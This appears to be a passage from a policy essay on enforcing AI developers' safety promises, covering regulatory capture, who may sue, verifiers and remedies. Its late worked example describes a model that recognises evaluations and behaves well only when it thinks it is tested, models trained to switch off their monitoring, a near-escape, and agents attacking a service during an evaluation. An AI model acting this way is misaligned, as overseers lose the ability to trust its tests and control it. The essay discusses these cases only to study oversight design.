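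An accusation of capture can also be used to pressure critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, and asked about their funding. It suspected Musk was backing some of them. The Midas Project said he had never funded it. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out whether a rival was paying for the criticism, but the cost of answering can badly hurt a small group, whoever its donors are.

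Publicity can distort a group's choices too. A lawsuit to freeze all frontier AI will attract more reporters and probably more donations than a request to fix one test, even if the fix would do more good.

An enforcer that depends on settlements for income also has a reason to pick defendants who will pay quickly, and to care less about what they do afterwards. Under Proposition 65, a California law requiring warnings about dangerous chemicals, private groups can sue without having suffered any harm and keep a quarter of the penalties. Businesses paid about $35 million to settle such claims in 2018, and roughly three quarters of that went on lawyers' fees and costs. Those fees may have been worthwhile where the claim led a company to remove a chemical from its product.

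In *Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite still thought advocates were worth having. Regulators and companies deal with each other repeatedly. If they cooperate, the company fixes problems willingly and the regulator doesn't punish trivial mistakes, which saves both of them money. But the same friendly relationship makes it easy for the regulator to overlook a serious violation.

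Their solution is to add a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to sue. A company that had won over the regulator would also have to win over the group. The group could also tell when leniency was sensible, unlike an outsider who hears only that the regulator did nothing.

Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a company might capture the group too, or that the group might be so zealous that it ruined useful cooperation. They wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place, so that a captured or unreasonable group could lose it. One advantage over letting everybody sue is that a developer with a beneficial revision to its promises would have to satisfy one well-informed group instead of 20 potential plaintiffs.

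Replacing a captured group works only if somebody can tell a good group from a bad one. Ordinary members might do this for an environmental group that holds elections, but a few large donors fund much of AI safety. If the same donors backed every competitor, replacing one group with another would change little. Someone would also have to choose the group, and a government that disliked strict enforcement could pick a lenient one.

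### A government with its own aims

Governments want things from AI developers besides safety, including economic growth, military power and political support. The White House both promotes the industry and oversees its safety promises, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once promoted and regulated nuclear power.

So far, it has kept that oversight close to the president. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the Accord's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents. The director of national intelligence chairs it. The government's main body for testing AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated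 Press story based on unnamed sources, reports that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could simply help the two coordinate, but it could also let political staff see an unwelcome test result before anyone else and discourage its publication.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government can press a company to loosen its safety limits. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the military under a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Contractors could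 then no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The government made a serious argument that laws and policies already governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that elected leaders, not a private company, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. It also said that Anthropic could influence how its models behaved, so commanders couldn't be sure Claude would work when they needed it. Anthropic told the courts that it had no way to alter or switch off the models the military was already using.

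The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

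The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude, particularly since the Pentagon had been willing to keep using the models if Anthropic dropped its two limits. New contract terms wouldn't have removed the danger if it came from Anthropic's control over Claude.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a close parallel to what could happen if a government controlled an enforcer. The Pentagon was not enforcing a safety promise, though. It was a customer that wanted Anthropic to drop limits Anthropic was keeping. The dispute also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since no company had made the Pentagon serve its purposes. But a government-controlled agency with a veto over revisions could quickly approve the removal of a limit that the government disliked. It could also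 investigate a developer's minor breaches until the developer gave way on something else, and each investigation might be justified on its own.

Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is now a vice chair of the task force that oversees the company's promises under the Accord.

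## Which safeguards reduce error and capture?

Legislators can limit the damage from a mistaken or captured enforcer by restricting who may sue, changing who decides, narrowing the question, setting rules for revisions, or making the enforcer try weaker remedies first. Other fields have tried most of these safeguards, and many reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

### Who may sue

The simplest restriction is to let only public officials enforce a promise, as SB 53 does. A developer then doesn't have to satisfy many groups with different opinions. But if the attorney general is busy, lacks evidence or is friendly with the company, nobody else can enforce the promise.

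Giving the power to several officials makes this less likely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the US Attorney General sue a developer for not following its framework. Any state attorney general who had signed up to receive developers' reports could also sue. If the federal government sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended, so developers wouldn't have to defend the same claim in several courts at once. But a federal government that wanted to protect a developer could bring a weak case and settle it for little money, and the states might then be unable to continue. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

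A law could also let private groups sue, but only after they warn the state and give the company time to correct the problem. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, someone harmed by a polluter must give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency, and can't sue if the state or federal government is already pursuing the violation in court. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs also can't sue over violations that are entirely in the past, because the notice would then have no purpose.

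Notice reduces false alarms because the company can clear up a misunderstanding and the state can take over a serious case. But it also lets every violator go unpunished once. A developer that released a model without a promised test could avoid a penalty by running the test during the 60-day notice period, even if millions of people had been using the untested model for months.

California's experience with its consumer privacy law shows when it works to give companies time to fix violations. The law at first gave them 30 days. In July 2021 the Attorney General reported that 75 percent of the companies he had notified met that deadline. That is a good result when the violation is a missing privacy notice, but a company can't take back data it has already sold. Before that report, voters had already decided that the correction period would no longer be automatic starting in 2023. For AI,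 it would make sense to allow time for correction when a developer publishes a document late, but not when it releases a model without its promised safeguards.

Rules about who pays legal costs also affect who sues. In most American cases, each side pays its own lawyers. Between 1980 and 1985, Florida made the loser in medical malpractice cases pay the winner's lawyers too. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that patients dropped more claims under this rule and won more often at trial, which suggests that it mostly discouraged weak claims. But doctors who lost could pay the other side's costs and patients often couldn't, and the state's medical association came to oppose the rule it had asked for.

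A loser-pays rule would work poorly in AI cases. If a developer spent $20 million on its defence, a nonprofit with an 80 percent chance of winning would still face an expected bill of $4 million, and would probably go bankrupt if it lost.

The federal programme for vaccine injuries does the opposite. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), it generally pays claimants' lawyers even when a claim fails, as long as the claim was brought in good faith and had a reasonable basis. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 cases, apparently as a formality before suing the manufacturer Merck. The official in charge refused to pay the lawyer for one of these cases but said he would have to judge every other request on its own facts. Paying for reasonable claims that fail therefore helps poor plaintiffs catch breaches, but somebody has to spend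 time identifying the unreasonable claims.

### Who decides

A neutral expert can reduce both kinds of error. The main drawbacks are delay, as with the two-year panel on breast implants, and the risk that a judge will follow a single expert who is wrong.

A specialist tribunal provides permanent expertise. Congress created the vaccine injury programme in 1986, after lawsuits over an old whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Congress created a mechanism to address rare vaccine injuries* (2026). People who think a vaccine injured them must first take their claim to one of at most eight special masters, who hear only these cases. Claimants don't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. If their injury is on an official list and appeared within a set period, the special master presumes the vaccine caused it.

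Congress wanted the vaccine injury compensation programme to decide claims within 240 days. A government study in 2014 found that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or three and a half without the many claims that vaccines caused autism. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom studied nearly three decades of the programme and concluded that its special procedures had largely failed to make decisions faster or more rational. She thinks some questions about causes are hard for anyone to decide, and that lawyers fight in a specialist court much as they do elsewhere. *“A Dose of Reality” Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (Reiss, 2015) replied that these findings are no reason to close the programme. That seems fair, because the programme also exists to keep manufacturers in the market and to spare claimants from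 proving fault.

An AI tribunal would have fewer similar cases to draw on. The vaccine programme had decided more than 14,000 claims by 2015 (Stanford News, 2015), and its special masters could compare many similar injuries. There might be five disputes over safety promises a year, each about a different model. The same few developers would also appear before the tribunal repeatedly, while most of their opponents would appear once, so the developers would have more opportunities to influence its members.

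### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield (2026) proposes "regulatory markets" in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, in which private companies do most of the regulating. The government would set a required outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would license several competing private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one and meet its technical requirements. The government would check the private regulators and take away the licences of those whose methods failed.

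The plan is meant to solve the shortage of skill, since private regulators could raise money and pay salaries that governments can't. Hadfield accepts that these regulators would have a reason to be lenient with their customers. But a regulator that lost its licence would lose all its business at once, so she thinks capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency, and may be less likely.

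To oversee private regulators, the government must be able to tell when one has failed. It could do that for self-driving cars by counting accidents. But a lenient regulator of biological risks might have a perfect record for years because nobody had yet tried to misuse the models it approved. The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker in a small market. If three private regulators shared six developers equally, closing one would leave two developers without a regulator. If the remaining regulators took on one each, their workloads would rise by half.

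California considered a version of this idea that heavily rewarded developers for taking part. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the original bill would have given developers immunity from lawsuits over harm from a certified model. An amended version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the bill stalled that year, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions dropped the presumption.

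Governor Newsom signed what was left of the bill on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to use these organizations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system underwent an approved kind of audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

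Dropping the legal shield removed the bill's main danger, which was that a lenient certificate would protect a careless developer. It also removed much of the reason to volunteer, because a developer would pay for a report that a plaintiff might later use against it.

Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act chose to make outside checks mandatory. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the Illinois law, the first state law to require such audits.

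| | California's SB 813 | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026 | Signed July 2026 | Before Congress |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, for large developers from 2028 | Yes, for very large developers |
| What does the verifier or auditor judge? | An AI system's risks or the controls around it | Whether the developer obeys the law's rules on frameworks | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
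| Can the government see the full report? | No general right | No explicit right | Yes, on request |

Other states have been more tentative. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, the policy group that sponsored SB 813. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires only a study.

The FRONTIER Act is closest to Hadfield's plan, but it would let each developer choose and pay its verifier, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Unlike Gujarat's old system, it would have the verifier send its reports to the Commerce Department at the same time as to the developer, and the department could order another assessment to check the findings.

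Another problem is that the bill's rule on revoking licences might lead cautious verifiers to list every weakness they can think of, much as agencies do in environmental impact statements. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would have less to lose from a bad judgement than an insurer would.

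Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, criticised the early version of SB 813 in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. He argued that private verifiers can't stop a reckless developer, and that the threat of a lawsuit won't deter people who believe their next model will transform the world. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses his criticism. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop.

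### What the enforcer judges

The Illinois audits mainly check whether a developer followed its own written plan. They produce few false alarms but miss a developer that follows an inadequate plan.

Some evidence suggests that planning rules can reduce harm. Fourteen American states required factories to write plans for using or releasing fewer toxic chemicals, usually without making them carry out the plans. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear found that these factories cut their toxic releases by almost 30 percent compared with others, but that the effect disappeared after about six years. The factories may have made the cheap improvements first and then run out of them.

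The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to judge safety itself, and would treat a model's safeguards as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could catch inadequate plans that a compliance audit misses, but it would let a private verifier decide for everyone whether a model's likely benefits, such as cures, justify a risk of mass death.

An enforcer could review the developer's process first and examine the safeguards themselves only after a serious incident or a sign that the process had failed. This would save effort and prevent many false alarms, but the enforcer would miss some inadequate safeguards until something went wrong.

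### Rules for revisions

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its reasons for an important change after making it. Publishing them afterward helps outsiders notice a bad change but not prevent it.

Merger law shows how advance notice can help. In 1957 the US government challenged El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of a competitor, and it took 17 years to separate the two companies. Since 1976, companies have had to report large mergers in advance and normally wait 30 days. Officials ask for more information about roughly 2 or 3 percent of them and let most of the rest proceed. A similar wait before developers change their safety promises would help an enforcer catch harmful changes without delaying the others for long. But the wait would do harm when a developer urgently needed to replace a failing safeguard.

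Expiry dates protect against ratcheting, since a promise that lapses after two years unless renewed can't outlive its usefulness by much. But a developer could get rid of an unwelcome promise by waiting. Expiry also creates a lot of work. From 1976, about three dozen American states passed "sunset" laws that closed agencies unless legislators renewed them. Around a dozen states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and led to few closures.

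An expiry date may work better on the enforcer's orders than on the developer's promises. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding based on current facts. A mistaken order would then end by itself, while the developer's promises would stay in force.

The last device is a cost-benefit test, like the NRC's backfit rule, that the enforcer must pass before tightening a requirement. It reduces false alarms when people can estimate the risk, but for AI they often can't. A safeguard that costs $100 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so an enforcer that had to prove it could hardly ever tighten a requirement.

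### Remedies and time limits

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and move up to fines, and then to closing the business, only if the company keeps resisting. This makes false alarms less harmful, because an unfair press release does less damage than an unfair injunction, but it doesn't prevent them.

Publicizing violations can be surprisingly effective. In a 2020 study, the economist Matthew Johnson estimated that one press release from the US workplace safety agency about an employer that had broken its rules improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would. An AI company that depends on its reputation for safety might be similarly sensitive to publicity.

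Fines deter a developer only if they exceed the gain from breaking the promise. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million a day, so releasing a model a month before its safeguards were ready might cost $30 million. If an extra month of sales were worth $300 million, the developer would have a good reason to release early and pay the fine. Starting with weak remedies is also dangerous when a developer is about to do something irreversible, such as publish a model's weights.

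The bill therefore has a separate procedure for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could stop work on a model at once but would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order would last at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to hold one and decide within 30 days, and would carry the burden of proof.

These deadlines would limit the harm from an honest mistake. They would help less against a captured government. The Secretary would be reviewing his own order, and no court could normally intervene until he made it final, so a president who wanted to punish a developer could have its best model stopped for six weeks.

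Short time limits on lawsuits let a company know when a dispute is over. They work well for published revisions, since a critic can read the new text and decide within 60 days whether to challenge it, but badly for hidden breaches. Vaccine claimants have three years to file, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that three people who had missed this deadline also could not sue Merck. If a developer secretly skips a test, a fair time limit would start only when outsiders could have found out.

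### A request to replace a test

Suppose a developer has promised to test every model before release in 500 staged scenarios, to see whether it tries to switch off the systems that monitor it. Its newest model behaves perfectly in all of them, but in 480 it writes in its reasoning that this is probably a test. The developer wants to replace the scenarios with new ones hidden among copies of its staff's real work, which would also free 30 people who run the old test. In this example, whose numbers are invented, the change would make people safer.

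Suppose each of eight advocacy groups can veto a developer's plan to replace an old test, and seven agree to the plan. The eighth refuses because the old test is the only one whose results outsiders can compare from year to year. That reason has some merit, but it doesn't justify keeping the test. Another group might accept the change but withhold consent until the developer made an unrelated concession, such as promising to turn down military work. If each group independently had a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be 34 percent.

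The developer could still add the new test without permission, but the veto would waste 30 people's time, and the developer would keep publishing a perfect score that means almost nothing.

The veto would work much better if the request were deceptive. Suppose the new test left out models that only the developer's staff use. If each group had a 30 percent chance of noticing the omission, the chance that at least one would notice would be 94 percent.

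**If an expert panel decides by a deadline**, the developer publishes its reasons on day 1 and gives the detailed evidence to a panel of five experts. It can't publish the new scenarios, because future models might learn them from the internet. The public has until day 30 to comment, and one group asks whether the test covers models used internally. The panel then tries both tests on 20 models that researchers have trained to switch off monitoring. The old test catches two and the new one catches 13.

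The panel has to decide by day 75. It approves the new test, provided the developer also uses it on internal models and keeps running 50 of the old scenarios for three months. If each expert is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 94 percent of the time. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the figure falls to 68 percent.

The experts may all make the same mistake. The panel could also draw the wrong conclusion from its experiment, since a test that catches models deliberately trained to deceive may miss one that learned to deceive in some other way. Outsiders also can't comment properly on scenarios they aren't allowed to see.

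The panel might also miss its deadline. If silence counts as approval, the developer can send thousands of pages just before the holidays, hoping the panel won't finish reading them in time. But the panel can block a change by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal. A sensible rule would start the clock only when the panel had the evidence it needed, and would count silence as approval only for changes the developer could easily reverse.

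The developer might plead an emergency. On day 5 it reports that its model almost escaped during the old test, and asks to stop using the test immediately. The report could be true, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. But the developer may also have planned to release the model on day 20, and an emergency would let it skip the test.

When a developer claims an emergency, the panel can let it stop the test at once but forbid it to release the model until the panel has ruled on the claim. The developer loses a few weeks of sales if the emergency is real and gains very little if it is false.

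This doesn't work if the developer says the delay itself is dangerous, for example because hospitals need the new model to stop an attack on their computers. The panel could then allow a release to those hospitals only, and check the claim within a few days. It would also need a large penalty for lying. If an early release were worth $300 million and the panel detected half of all false emergencies, the fine would have to exceed $600 million to make lying unprofitable. A fine of $1 million a day for 45 days would total only $45 million.

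### Do these shields also protect guilty developers?

An advocate could object, with good reason, that any rule protecting an innocent developer from an enforcer also protects a guilty one. A developer that skipped a test gets the same 60 days' notice as one whose accuser misread a document, and the 1995 limits on securities lawsuits discouraged good cases along with bad ones.

The objection applies more to some safeguards than to others. Suppose private groups want to bring 100 cases, of which 60 are mistaken and 40 are justified. A rule that stops half of them at random, such as an arbitrary limit on the number of cases, prevents 30 false alarms but misses 20 breaches. It is worthwhile only if a missed breach does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. An expert review that stops half of the mistaken cases and a tenth of the justified ones also prevents 30 false alarms but misses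 only four breaches, so it is worthwhile if a missed breach does less than 7.5 times as much harm.

For catastrophic risks, the harm from a missed breach could be much greater than that, and even the expert review might then do more harm than good. Legislators can help the review miss fewer breaches by letting plaintiffs see internal documents before the experts rule, though this would somewhat burden developers that have done nothing wrong. They can also make a period for correcting violations less useful to a guilty developer by requiring it to publish each violation it corrects and denying it a second correction period if it repeats the violation.
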